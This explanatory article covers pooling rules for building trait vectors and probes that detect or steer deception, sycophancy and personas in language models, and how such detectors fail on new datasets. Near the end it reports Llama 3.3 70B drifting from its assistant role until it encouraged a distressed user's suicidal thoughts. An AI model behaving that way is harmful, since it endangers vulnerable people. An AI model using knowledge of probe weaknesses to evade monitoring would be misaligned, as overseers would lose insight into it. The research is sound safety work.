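# Pooling methods for behavioural-trait vectors and probes, and how well they transfer across datasets

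## From token activations to a trait vector

A trait vector is a direction in a language model's internal state that researchers associate with a behavioural trait, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy). Researchers use these directions for probing and steering. A probe is a small classifier that measures how far the internal state lies along a direction and flags text in which the trait seems present. Steering adds the direction to the internal state while the model runs, to change what the model writes.

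A language model produces one internal vector per token (a word or a piece of one), and a reply can run to hundreds of tokens. Building a trait vector or a probe therefore requires a rule for reducing many vectors, or many scores, to one, a step called pooling. The usual options are to average them, keep only the last, or learn how much weight to give each. The choice determines which parts of a text a probe can respond to, and it affects whether a probe that works on one dataset still works on another.

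### Activations and token spans

Modern language models update a vector for each token, called its activation, at every layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the activation at a given layer as the sum of the token's input embedding and the outputs of all the blocks up to that layer. According to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, while Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and 8,192. A 56-token exchange therefore produces 1,792 activations in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers normally choose one layer, often the one that best separates labelled examples, which still leaves 56 vectors.

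Those 56 vectors differ in how much of the text they can reflect, because in these models a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The activation at the first word of a reply reflects the prompt and that word, while the activation at the last word can reflect the whole exchange. This is the main reason to expect the final token to be informative. It may not be, though, because the model is trained to predict the next token, which doesn't require it to summarize the speaker's honesty at the end of the text.

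Researchers also choose which tokens to pool. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) show how this choice depends on the trait. They use contrastive pairs, which are matched examples where only one shows the trait. In a deception pair, the opening instruction describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. Both versions then contain the same unfinished statement about Pluto. Bajwa and Poesio read activations only from that statement, which covers 7 of the 56 tokens. The opening instruction contains the label, so a probe with access to it could succeed by detecting the word "deceptive".

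For their sycophancy pairs, Bajwa and Poesio instead average over the reply alone, which is 12 to 14 tokens out of about 85. For example, a user claims that the city of Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or names Kyrgyzstan. For high-stakes requests, where the whole situation determines the label, the span covers all the content words. They leave out the formatting markers that chat templates insert around each turn. These markers were identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a high-stakes training example, so including them would have meant averaging mostly over tokens that did not differ between the classes. Two papers that both report "mean pooling" may therefore have averaged over quite different sets of tokens.

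### Two ways to get a direction

Suppose that each example now has a single vector x. The simplest way to get a direction is the difference of means. The researcher averages the vectors of the examples that show the trait (μ⁺), averages those of the examples that do not (μ⁻), and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new example is scored by θ·x, the dot product of the direction and the example's vector. The method requires no training and can work with very little data. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) build such a direction from ten labelled pairs in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an audit of detectors that check text against written rules. When the pairs are matched, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members have in common.

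Logistic regression is the other common method. It fits a weight vector θ and an offset b so that σ(θ·x + b) is high for positive examples and low for negative ones, where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The learned θ serves as the direction. Activations have thousands of coordinates and training sets often have only hundreds of examples, so many weight vectors can separate the training set perfectly. Researchers add a penalty on large weights to choose among them.

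The difference of means ignores variation within a class, while the alternative accounts for it. Sadeghi and Becker describe this alternative with the Fisher discriminant, θ ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary widely. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression approaches this direction as the amount of data grows. In the three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, directions near the best detector had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.) In all three models, steering for truthfulness and sentiment worked best closer to the difference of means, so a good detection score is weak evidence that the same vector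 will steer well.

A difference of means can also partly encode an artefact that all the positive examples share, such as the way a researcher edited the prompts. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed mean differences for six properties and found that one shared component dominated them, which the paper interprets as a signal that "the prompt has been modified". Trained probes for the same properties pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.05 in one large model.

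A low cosine between two directions does not by itself show that they would rank examples differently, though. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten logistic probes for toxic comments had an average pairwise cosine of 0.25, although all were trained by the same procedure on different 500-comment samples from the same dataset. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers an explanation. Activations vary along relatively few directions, and two probes can differ along all the others without ranking any example differently. In that paper, ordinary cosine predicted only moderately well how probes would perform on other domains (R² of 0.56), while a version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it predicted this almost perfectly (0.98).

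### The four basic pooling rules

Let the span contain n tokens with activations a₁ to aₙ. The formulas below follow McKenzie and colleagues, in slightly simplified notation.

| Pooling rule | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σₜ θ·aₜ |
| Last token | θ·aₙ |
| Max | the largest of θ·a₁, …, θ·aₙ |
| Attention (single head) | Σₜ wₜ (v·aₜ), with wₜ = exp(q·aₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q·aᵤ) |

Attention pooling has two trained vectors. The query q determines each token's weight, and v determines the value the probe takes from that token. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Some probes run several queries, or heads, in parallel. Others take the highest average over a sliding window of tokens. The MultiMax design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) takes the highest-scoring token for each head.

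"Max pooling" can also mean taking the maximum of each activation coordinate separately across tokens, as in *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov et al., 2025) and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). The resulting vector can combine values from many different tokens. In what follows, max pooling means taking the highest token score.

For mean pooling with a fixed linear probe, it makes no difference whether one averages before or after scoring:

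(1/n) Σₜ (θ·aₜ + b) = θ·((1/n) Σₜ aₜ) + b

Scoring every token and averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring the average, because each score is a dot product and dot products distribute over sums. A researcher can therefore display a score for every token and know that these scores average to the score for the whole text.

The equality does not hold for the other cases. The highest token score depends on a single token's activation, which cannot be recovered from the average. Attention pooling keeps a weighted version of the equality, but the weights depend on the activations, so two texts with the same plain average can receive different scores. The equality also fails for a nonlinear probe. Suppose one text has token scores of 4 and −2, and another has 0.9 and 0.9. The first has the higher mean score, 1 against 0.9. But if the probe converts each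 token score to a probability with σ before averaging, the second text scores higher, at about 0.71 against 0.55.

Even with a linear probe and mean pooling, the equality holds only once θ is fixed. Sadeghi and Becker treat estimating a direction from training texts and scoring new texts with it as separate steps. Training on single tokens can produce a different direction from training on per-text averages. Suppose the deceptive class contains two texts, one of 10 tokens and one of 90. If every token is a training example, the long text gets 90% of the weight in the class mean, but if the researcher averages each text first, each gets half. With logistic regression, the directions can also differ because averaging reduces the noise peculiar to individual tokens but keeps the variation between whole texts, which changes the pattern of variation the regression has to correct for.

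In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of pooling rules, the mean-pooled variant estimates a new direction from averaged activations, whereas the max-pooled variant takes the direction from last tokens and applies it to every token. If max pooling performs poorly in this design, the reason may only be that a last-token direction does not suit the other positions.

Mean pooling and last-token pooling give the same direction when two matched texts have equal length and differ only in their final token. The activations at all earlier tokens are identical because they cannot depend on later tokens. The mean-pooled difference is therefore exactly the last-token difference divided by n, the number of tokens. Any harm from averaging then arises at the scoring step, where averaging over a new text adds noise from all its other tokens.

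### Ranking, thresholds and new datasets

Most pooling experiments use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. For example, if a probe scores five deceptive replies and four honest ones, there are 20 deceptive-honest pairs. If the deceptive reply scores higher in 17 of them and lower in the other 3, the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

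An AUROC is hard to interpret unless you know which data it was computed on. The easier test is to train the probe on most of a dataset and test it on the rest, say 20% of the examples. This detects a probe that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a quirk of the dataset, since the held-out examples share it. A harder test uses a different dataset, with another source, format or topic. Bajwa and Poesio run both tests for deception, using held-out facts in the original format and separate scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie.

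*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that five activation-based detectors had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on data like their training data, but 0.701 to 0.860 when applied unchanged to a set of closely matched cases.

A detector in use also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a reply, and a threshold can fail on new data even when the ranking of replies stays the same. Suppose honest replies score 0 on average and deceptive ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 1 flags 16% of the honest replies. If a second dataset has longer prompts that raise every score by 2, the ranking and the AUROC (about 0.92) don't change, but the old threshold now flags 84% of the honest replies. *REDE* (2026), a study of cancer biomarkers, describes how a shift between laboratory platforms or patient groups can likewise preserve the ranking while moving both classes across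 a fixed cut-off.

Sadhu and colleagues found much the same with their compliance detector, which reads the final token. They held out each of eleven datasets in turn, pooled examples from the other ten, and tested on the one held out. Average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when the direction came from the same dataset as the test. Thresholds transferred far worse. At a setting meant to catch 95% of positives, a threshold carried over from other domains produced false-positive rates of 77% to 94%. A few labelled examples from the new domain can correct a threshold, but they cannot correct scores that no longer rank positives above negatives. In *The Entanglement Wall*, substantial errors remained even when the threshold was free to adapt to the matched cases.

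Good ranking on a new dataset is not conclusive either, because some of what transfers between datasets may be vocabulary. In Sadhu and colleagues' leave-one-out test, a model that only counted words also averaged 0.728.

### How averaging dilutes or collects a signal

A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates why no pooling rule can be best for every trait. Suppose a fixed probe gives each token a score. In a text without the trait, the scores are noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r between any two tokens. In a text with the trait, k of the n tokens score higher by s.

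Mean pooling spreads the signal over all n tokens, so the average rises by ks/n. Averaging also reduces the noise, to a standard deviation of sqrt((1 + (n−1)r)/n). The separation between the two kinds of text, in units of noise, is the ratio of the two:

d = (ks/n) / sqrt((1 + (n−1)r)/n)

If the scores follow a normal distribution, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The √2 appears because AUROC compares the scores of two texts, and both scores are noisy. For last-token pooling, d is s if the last token carries the signal and 0 otherwise.

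| Where the signal sits | Mean | Last token | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 3 on the last of 12 tokens, r = 0 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| s = 3 on the last of 120 tokens, r = 0 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| s = 0.5 on each of 100 tokens, r = 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

In the first two rows a strong signal sits on one token. The separation under mean pooling is s/√n, so it shrinks as the text grows, and at 120 tokens the probe does little better than chance. The last token is unaffected by length. But this depends entirely on the signal being at the end. Move it to the fifth token and, in this simple model, last-token pooling drops to 0.5, while the mean and the maximum stay where they were. (A real model may carry some of the information forward to later tokens, which softens the loss.)

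In the third row, every token carries a weak signal, and averaging works best. Its advantage depends on how correlated the noise is across tokens. If the noise were independent, the AUROC would exceed 0.999. At r = 0.2, tokens share some noise that averaging cannot remove, so d stays below s/√r, about 1.12, and the AUROC stays below 0.79, however long the text is. A thousand tokens on one topic and in one style may be equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent readings.

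Ennadir and colleagues find a related square-root factor by a different method. For a simplified transformer, they derive upper limits on how readily a small change in the input produces a large change in the pooled output. The limit for averaging contains a factor of 1/√n that the limit for last-token pooling lacks. They conclude that averaging suits tasks where global structure matters, but loses detail in single tokens.

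Max pooling looks like a sensible compromise in the table because it finds a strong token wherever it sits, but the maximum of pure noise rises with length. The highest of 12 independent noise scores is about 1.6 on average. With 120 scores it is about 2.6, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2, which is above the average score of a token with a signal of 3. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument about attention inside the model, that a relevant token competes with the highest of many irrelevant scores and the average irrelevant score hardly matters.

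Differences in text length affect thresholds most. If a max-pooled probe's threshold gives 5% false positives on 12-token texts, a harmless 120-token text has ten times as many chances to cross it. With independent noise, the false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same probe can therefore produce more false positives on a new dataset of the same kind of text just because the replies are longer.

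### What an average can hide, and what it can gather

Averaging can dilute a difference between texts, and it can also remove the difference completely. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with two tokens per text and two numbers per token. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Abnormal texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The two kinds of text are easy to tell apart on a plot of their tokens, but both average to roughly (0, 0), so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can separate them from the average alone.

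Hofmann and colleagues trained an attention-style pooling rule on the normal texts alone. The learned vector settled near one of the two normal token positions, and the resulting score separated the two groups perfectly. Max pooling along a suitable direction would also work. Along θ = (1, 1), the tokens of a normal text score about 2 and −2, while those of an abnormal text both score about 0, so the maxima differ even though the means are equal.

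In their larger experiments, on a news summarisation model, their method cut the false-positive rate from 27.84% for the best competing method to 4.67%, at a setting that accepts 95% of normal inputs. This shows that averaging can discard useful information in token-level structure. However, the task was to recognise inputs unlike the training data, and the method changed more than the pooling rule, so the result does not show that a deception probe with attention pooling will transfer better to a new dataset.

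The best evidence for averaging comes from Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, a study of which vector best represents what a model is writing about. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open language model, 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption, and the researchers reduced the final-layer activations to one vector in several ways. They also ran the images through a separate vision model. A good text vector should place two captions close together when their images are similar according to the vision model. Centred kernel alignment measures how closely the two patterns of similarity agree.

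Averaging over all generated tokens gave an alignment of 0.4106. The best single token position gave 0.2910, even though the researchers picked that position for its alignment. Taking the maximum of each coordinate gave 0.3505. Weights derived from attention gave 0.2932, but these weights differ from the trained query of an attention probe, so the result is only weak evidence against attention pooling as defined above.

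Wang and colleagues tested whether averaging helps only because it cancels noise. They added random noise around the averaged vectors and shuffled which image belonged to which caption. The average aligned better than its noisy versions when the pairs were correct, but not when they were shuffled. Combining the first, middle and final thirds of a reply also beat any one third alone. Both results fit the idea that different parts of a reply carry different pieces of the content, unlike the case in the third row of the table, where every token carries the same weak signal.

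Averaging over prompt tokens, however, did no better than using the best single tokens near the prompt's end. Its alignment was 0.184, less than half the value for generated text. Early prompt tokens precede most of the caption, so including them can dilute the average. A finding about mean pooling over replies is therefore weak evidence about mean pooling over user requests, and the choice of token span may matter as much as the choice of pooling rule.

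The study measured the content of scenes and has no labels for deception, sycophancy or any other trait. A trait may appear in only one word of a reply, as in the Bishkek example, even when the content is spread over the whole reply. When Qwen3 processed replies that a weaker model, OLMo3, had written, averaging helped at first but began to hurt as later tokens were included. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later tokens contained claims that contradicted what Qwen3 had learned, such as placing a Dublin power station in Canada. In the reverse test, OLMo3's activations aligned better on Qwen3's text than on its own. For researchers who build vectors from ready-made text, whether averaging helps can therefore depend on who wrote the text and how long it is.

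## Trait vectors for steering: averaging the response or choosing a token

Many recent papers on steering build their trait vectors with a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which averages activations over the model's whole reply. Few researchers have checked whether other tokens would give a better vector.

### The persona-vector recipe

The model generates both sets of contrasting responses used to build a trait vector. For a sycophancy vector, a researcher has the model answer the same questions under two system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation), one with instructions to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy and the other with instructions to be candid.

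The number of questions varies between studies. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026), a study of AI tutors and graders, used 20 questions per trait and five wordings of each instruction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) built an altruism vector from 50 moral dilemmas, each paired with five altruistic and five non-altruistic instructions, for 500 combinations in total. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used 40 questions per trait and sampled three answers of up to 1,000 tokens to each question.

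A model may ignore or refuse an instruction, so a second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Sun and Zhang keep a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. *Neural Transparency* (2025) also uses a cut-off of 50 but filters the two sides separately, which can mix differences in topic into the vector. For example, if the filter removes most of the sycophantic answers to questions about medicine but keeps the candid ones, the difference between the two averages will partly reflect medicine. Filtering whole pairs avoids this by keeping the same questions on both sides.

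The researcher next averages the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer. The trait vector is the difference of means over the answers that passed the filter, with each answer weighted equally regardless of length. The average excludes the system prompt, which states the label. However, the activations at each answer token can depend on earlier tokens, so if the system prompt is still in the context when the researcher reads the activations, the average may reflect the instruction as well as the behaviour. For models that reason at length before answering, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages only over the tokens after the reasoning.

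Researchers usually pick the layer by how well it steers, or by a rule of thumb based on earlier steering work. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering* tried many layers and took the one with the highest trait score among those where the text stayed coherent. Wu and Henriksson used the middle of each model, and Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The choice can matter a great deal, at least for some interventions. When *Steering at the Source* (2026) added vectors to the attention output of individual layers, traits grew substantially only at layer 20 in a Qwen model (layer 19 for hallucination) and layer 14 in a Llama model. A layer chosen for steering is not necessarily the best one for detection.

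To steer, the researcher multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it at the chosen layer.

*SYNC* (2026) gives the usual argument for averaging, which is that a persona is carried by "a response as a whole rather than by any single token". It adds that two averaged responses to the same prompt differ only in how they express the persona, so subtracting them leaves the persona direction. This is a strong assumption, because a candid answer may also be longer than a sycophantic one, contain more figures or use more headings, and the subtraction keeps any such difference that recurs across questions. *SYNC* also trains a vector directly to make the model more likely to produce the desired responses, which avoids having to choose a pooling method but requires a training run for each persona.

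### The recipe at scale

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the recipe to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover clinicians' behaviour (17), general style and disposition (19), primary teaching (8) and work as an autonomous agent (9). Zeng and colleagues used 40 questions for each trait and steered at six strengths, from 0 to 2.5, and a judge scored the results from 0 to 100.

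They call a trait natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if the model starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It is intractable if the model starts below 70 and steering adds little, or if the recipe gives no usable vector. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and 1 intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and 5 intractable, and the recipe failed for the remaining trait, "evil".

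Even a good vector can produce a small steering gain if the model already shows the trait strongly. Both models naturally showed all nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness and curiosity, and a trait that scores 90 before steering can rise by at most 10 points. The vector might still detect the trait well, but the study did not test this.

The recipe failed for "evil" before the pooling step, because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the answers when the word appeared in the system prompt, which left no positive examples to average. Zeng and colleagues then took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and used it to steer the original. This worked, although some refusals remained in the model's reasoning. A suitable direction was therefore available, but the recipe had no text from which to extract it.

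Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, ran a similar pipeline on a larger scale, in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They started with 275 roles, such as jester and oracle. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge grouped these by how fully the model had taken on the role. They computed vectors only for groups with at least ten answers, by averaging activations over all response tokens, normally at the middle layer. They then repeated the process with 240 traits, from conscientious to flippant.

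In both runs, the main direction of variation separated characters or traits close to the default assistant from those far from it. But on ordinary chat replies, the main components of the role vectors accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the reply. A response average therefore contains much besides character, and the recipe relies on the subtraction to remove it.

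The two studies show that averaging over the response can produce working vectors for many traits. Neither study varied the pooling rule, so their results don't show that averaging is the best choice.

### Tests of the response average

Wu and Henriksson computed three vectors for each of seven traits, one from the average over the prompt, one from the average over the response, and one from the last prompt token. They used only the response average in their experiments, to match the code they had built on, so their study does not compare how well the three perform.

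In the most direct test, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), Han, Lim and colleagues studied ten human values, such as benevolence and power, which are similar to behavioural traits but not the same. They had models answer 26,334 real user queries both with no system prompt and with one that named a value to prioritize. A judge labelled each answer by whether it expressed the value. Within each condition, they subtracted the average activation of the answers that did not express the value from the average of those that did.

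They then rebuilt the vectors from only the first five, middle five or final five response tokens. They tested these vectors by steering the models during a standard values questionnaire with a six-point scale. The table shows the change in the average score for the target value.

| Model and extraction condition | All tokens | First 5 | Middle 5 | Final 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no system prompt | +2.43 | +2.10 | +0.13 | +0.96 |
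| Qwen2.5-7B, value prompt | +2.84 | +2.29 | +0.81 | +1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no system prompt | +1.42 | −0.12 | −1.41 | −1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, value prompt | +1.88 | +0.62 | −1.76 | −1.20 |

Averaging over all tokens had the largest effect in every row. Han and colleagues conclude that information about values is spread over the whole response, but the Qwen results fit this only partly. If the information were spread evenly, any five tokens should work about equally well, since averaging over thousands of answers removes most of the noise. Instead, the first five tokens gave 81% to 86% of the effect of averaging over all tokens, and the middle five gave 5% to 29%. This also conflicts with the expectation that later tokens work better because they can draw on more text.

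Han and colleagues applied all the vectors at the same steering weight of 5, but the best weight may differ between them. Some of the negative scores for Llama could therefore come from steering too strongly rather than from a wrong direction. The study also has no single-token condition, so its results cannot show how the response average compares with the last token alone.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) does include the last token in its comparison. Its method trains a classifier to tell prompts with a persona instruction from prompts without one, removes the direction the classifier found, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than chance. At layer 20, this took 18 to 36 directions per persona. The method then scales the part of the activations along those directions up or down.

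For a persona that uses emoji, Malik and ElSherief compared averaging over the whole input, averaging over the instruction alone, and taking the last input token. Averaging over the whole input gave the strongest control, with a slope of 0.39 between the scaling factor and the emoji score, and answer quality stayed about as stable as with the other rules. The comparison covers only one surface-level persona at one layer. The tokens also came from the prompt, including the persona instruction, so the result provides little evidence about averaging over responses.

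In the same study, Malik and ElSherief tested transfer, but only with the whole-input average. They extracted each persona from mathematics problems and measured how much of the range of control remained on other tasks. The range shrank by 77% for the emoji persona on general instructions and by 15% for the persona that answers in Chinese on a different set of mathematics problems, but grew by 163% for refusal on harmful requests. With a difference-of-means vector, the range instead grew for emoji and Chinese and shrank by 41% for refusal. Such large differences under one pooling rule suggest that the trait, the new task and the method of finding the direction also matter a lot for transfer.

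In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) provide the clearest numerical comparison of the mean and the last token, though for languages rather than a trait. They gave a model six worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. To help it switch languages, they added a language vector, the average difference in activations between parallel texts in the two languages. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over 12 languages.

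| Steering vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01% |
| Mean over all tokens | 65.87% |
| Last token | 59.92% |

The mean beat the last token in 11 of the 12 languages and tied in Japanese, where steering did not help. But part of the gain is unrelated to language, because Kirtane and Huang chose the layer, strength and position for each language on validation data, and even a random direction can benefit from such a search. Random vectors of the same length reached 62.43%, which was better than the last-token vector.

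Averaging suits language because language affects nearly every word of a text. The test may also have put the last token at a disadvantage. In the mathematics data, both versions of each text contained the same English reasoning, so the text near the end may have differed little between the languages. Kirtane and Huang suspect punctuation and other effects of position. These problems may not arise for a trait that shows in how an answer ends.

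Kirtane and Huang's mean-pooled vectors transferred well between some tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, vectors from a language inference task raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 73.64% to 77.04%, slightly more than vectors from the mathematics problems themselves did (76.53%). Transfer to and from a second set of word problems was less reliable and sometimes lowered accuracy. They did not repeat these transfer tests with last-token vectors.

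Traits that occupy only part of a text also provide indirect, though mixed, evidence. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that rhyme was among the hardest traits to steer, while rhetorical questions and bullet points were among the easiest. The paper suggests that rhyme is hard to steer because it matters mostly at the ends of lines. Averaging over the response would dilute such a trait, but the difficulty may instead come from how steering is applied, since it usually adds the same vector at every token.

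### Choosing a token by the model's own attention

Researchers who use a single token have to choose which one. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* that this choice matters a lot. They tested 512 concepts in five classes: fears, love of a particular place, personas, academic experts and moods.

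For each concept, they used 400 prompts asking for the model's thoughts on a general statement, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half the prompts began with a prefix that activates the concept, such as an instruction to personify someone afraid of marriage. The researchers read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model responded. In Llama-3.1-8B, every prompt ends with the same four tokens from the chat template: a marker that opens the assistant's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline.

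Davarmanesh and colleagues extracted a vector from each of these tokens and steered the model with it. A judge checked the steered model's answers to five questions per concept, counting only the best answer across several steering strengths. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Token used | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
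| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Newline | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

For moods, the success rate was 72.5% with the opening marker and 99.0% with the closing marker, two tokens later. For fears, the same change reduced success from 74.5% to 10.3%. All four tokens come after the whole prompt, so each can draw on everything in it, but how much usable information about a concept the model puts at each token depends on the concept. The newline, which is the last token of the prompt, was not the best single choice for any of the five classes.

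These figures come from a nonlinear learning method, but the difference of means gave similar results. Success for fears fell from 72.5% at the opening marker to 5.9% at the closing marker, while success for moods rose from 53.9% to 97.1%.

The researchers could not test every combination, since four tokens in 32 layers give 4³² possibilities. They used the model's attention instead. In each layer, a token draws on itself and earlier tokens with weights that add up to 1. Write A(t, j) for the weight that token t gives to token j in prompt p. At each layer, the method picks the token

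t* = argmaxₜ maxₚ Σⱼ A(t, j)

where t ranges over the four template tokens, p over the prompts with the prefix, and j over the tokens of the prefix. In other words, it picks the token that pays the most attention to the prefix in any single prompt. Averaging over prompts instead of taking the maximum lowered the success rate from 78.2% to 73.1%. Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried picking the token whose activation changed most when they added the prefix, which worked less well.

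Much of the improvement comes from matching the token to the class of concept. Using the best single token for each class, if it were known in advance, would average 73.5%, against 78.2% for the attention rule. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the expert class, where the attention rule scores 78.6% and the best single token scores 54.7%. Using different tokens in different layers seems to help for this class.

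This procedure differs from attention pooling, in which a probe learns a query vector from labelled examples and uses it to compute new weights for each text it scores. Davarmanesh and colleagues train no weights at this step. They use the model's existing attention to choose one token per layer, and they keep that choice for every prompt. The rule therefore cannot learn to favour tokens that happen to separate the classes in one dataset, as a trained query can. However, it needs a known prefix, which is missing when a model becomes deceptive without being told to. The rule helps to build a vector but does not determine which tokens to read in a new conversation.

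The researchers also used attention to the prefix in training. Instead of giving every prompt with the prefix a label of 1, they used the chosen token's attention to the prefix as the label, so that prompts where the prefix had little influence counted for less. This raised the average success rate from 78.2% to 94.8%. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, however, it lowered the rate from 83.0% to 72.5%, and gave a small improvement only with three times as much data.

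The experiment did not test the usual method of averaging over the response, so it does not show that a well-chosen token works better. The best position for extraction can also differ between models because their chat templates add different numbers of tokens, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out.

### What the vectors measure when nobody steers

All of these comparisons between token positions measured steering, so they don't show which position gives the best detector. A direction that works well for detection may work less well for steering. Han and colleagues also trained logistic regression probes on their activations. The probes classified answers well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.95, but their directions steered less effectively than the difference of means in both models. For Qwen2.5-7B with a value prompt,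 the gain was 1.87 points with the probe direction and 2.84 with the difference of means.

Sun and Zhang used their altruism vector both to steer the model and to measure altruism. They built it from moral dilemmas and tested it on six economic games, a modest test of transfer. To measure altruism, they averaged the activations over each response and took the dot product with the vector. Instructions to be altruistic raised both this score and the judge's rating. But responses with no instruction scored about the same as responses with selfish instructions, so the score identified strong altruism but did not rank responses across the whole range from selfish to altruistic. They reported no AUROC and used only the response average.

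In a game of dividing $100, steering with the same vector raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. With a forgiveness vector, stronger steering in several games made the model sound more forgiving to the judge while its choices became less forgiving. A response average may be prone to this problem because the decision takes up only a few tokens and the justification fills most of the answer, so the vector may mainly capture how a forgiving player talks. Sun and Zhang did not test this explanation, which would require extracting a vector from the decision tokens alone.

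### The same trait under another persona

Nearly all of these vectors come from a model in its usual role as an assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait vectors while the model was prompted to play other characters. The vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially depending on the character, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also coincided with differences in how the vectors steered and how well probes worked.

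A different pooling rule may not help with this. Suppose a trait shifts every token's activation by δ when the model is its usual self, and by δ′ when it plays another character. A vector from the usual setting points along δ, so on the new character's replies the trait raises each token's score by δ·δ′. The mean and the last-token score then rise by exactly that amount, as do the maximum and any weighted average with fixed weights that add up to 1. If δ and δ′ are equally long, their cosine is 0.5 and the noise is the same in all directions, the separation between texts with and without the trait is halved. A probe with a separation of 2 would fall from an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.76, whichever of these rules it used. (In practice the shift may vary from token to token, and then the pooling rule could still make some difference.)

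A low cosine alone would not prove that detection suffers, but here probe performance varied too.

Han and colleagues found something similar without changing the character. The vector for a value differed depending on whether the model expressed that value because of a system prompt or unprompted. The two vectors overlapped, but the part found only in the prompted one made the model follow instructions more in general, even in unrelated tasks such as jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules). This is a concern for the persona-vector recipe, which uses system prompts to produce the trait. A sycophancy vector built this way may partly capture instruction-following, which would be absent when a model flatters a user unprompted.

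Models also leave their usual role without being told to. Lu and colleagues tracked the average activation of each turn and found that models drifted away from the default assistant when users were emotionally vulnerable or when they pressed the models to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. A probe built on ordinary assistant replies may be least reliable in such conversations.

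## Detecting high-stakes conversations with fixed and learned pooling

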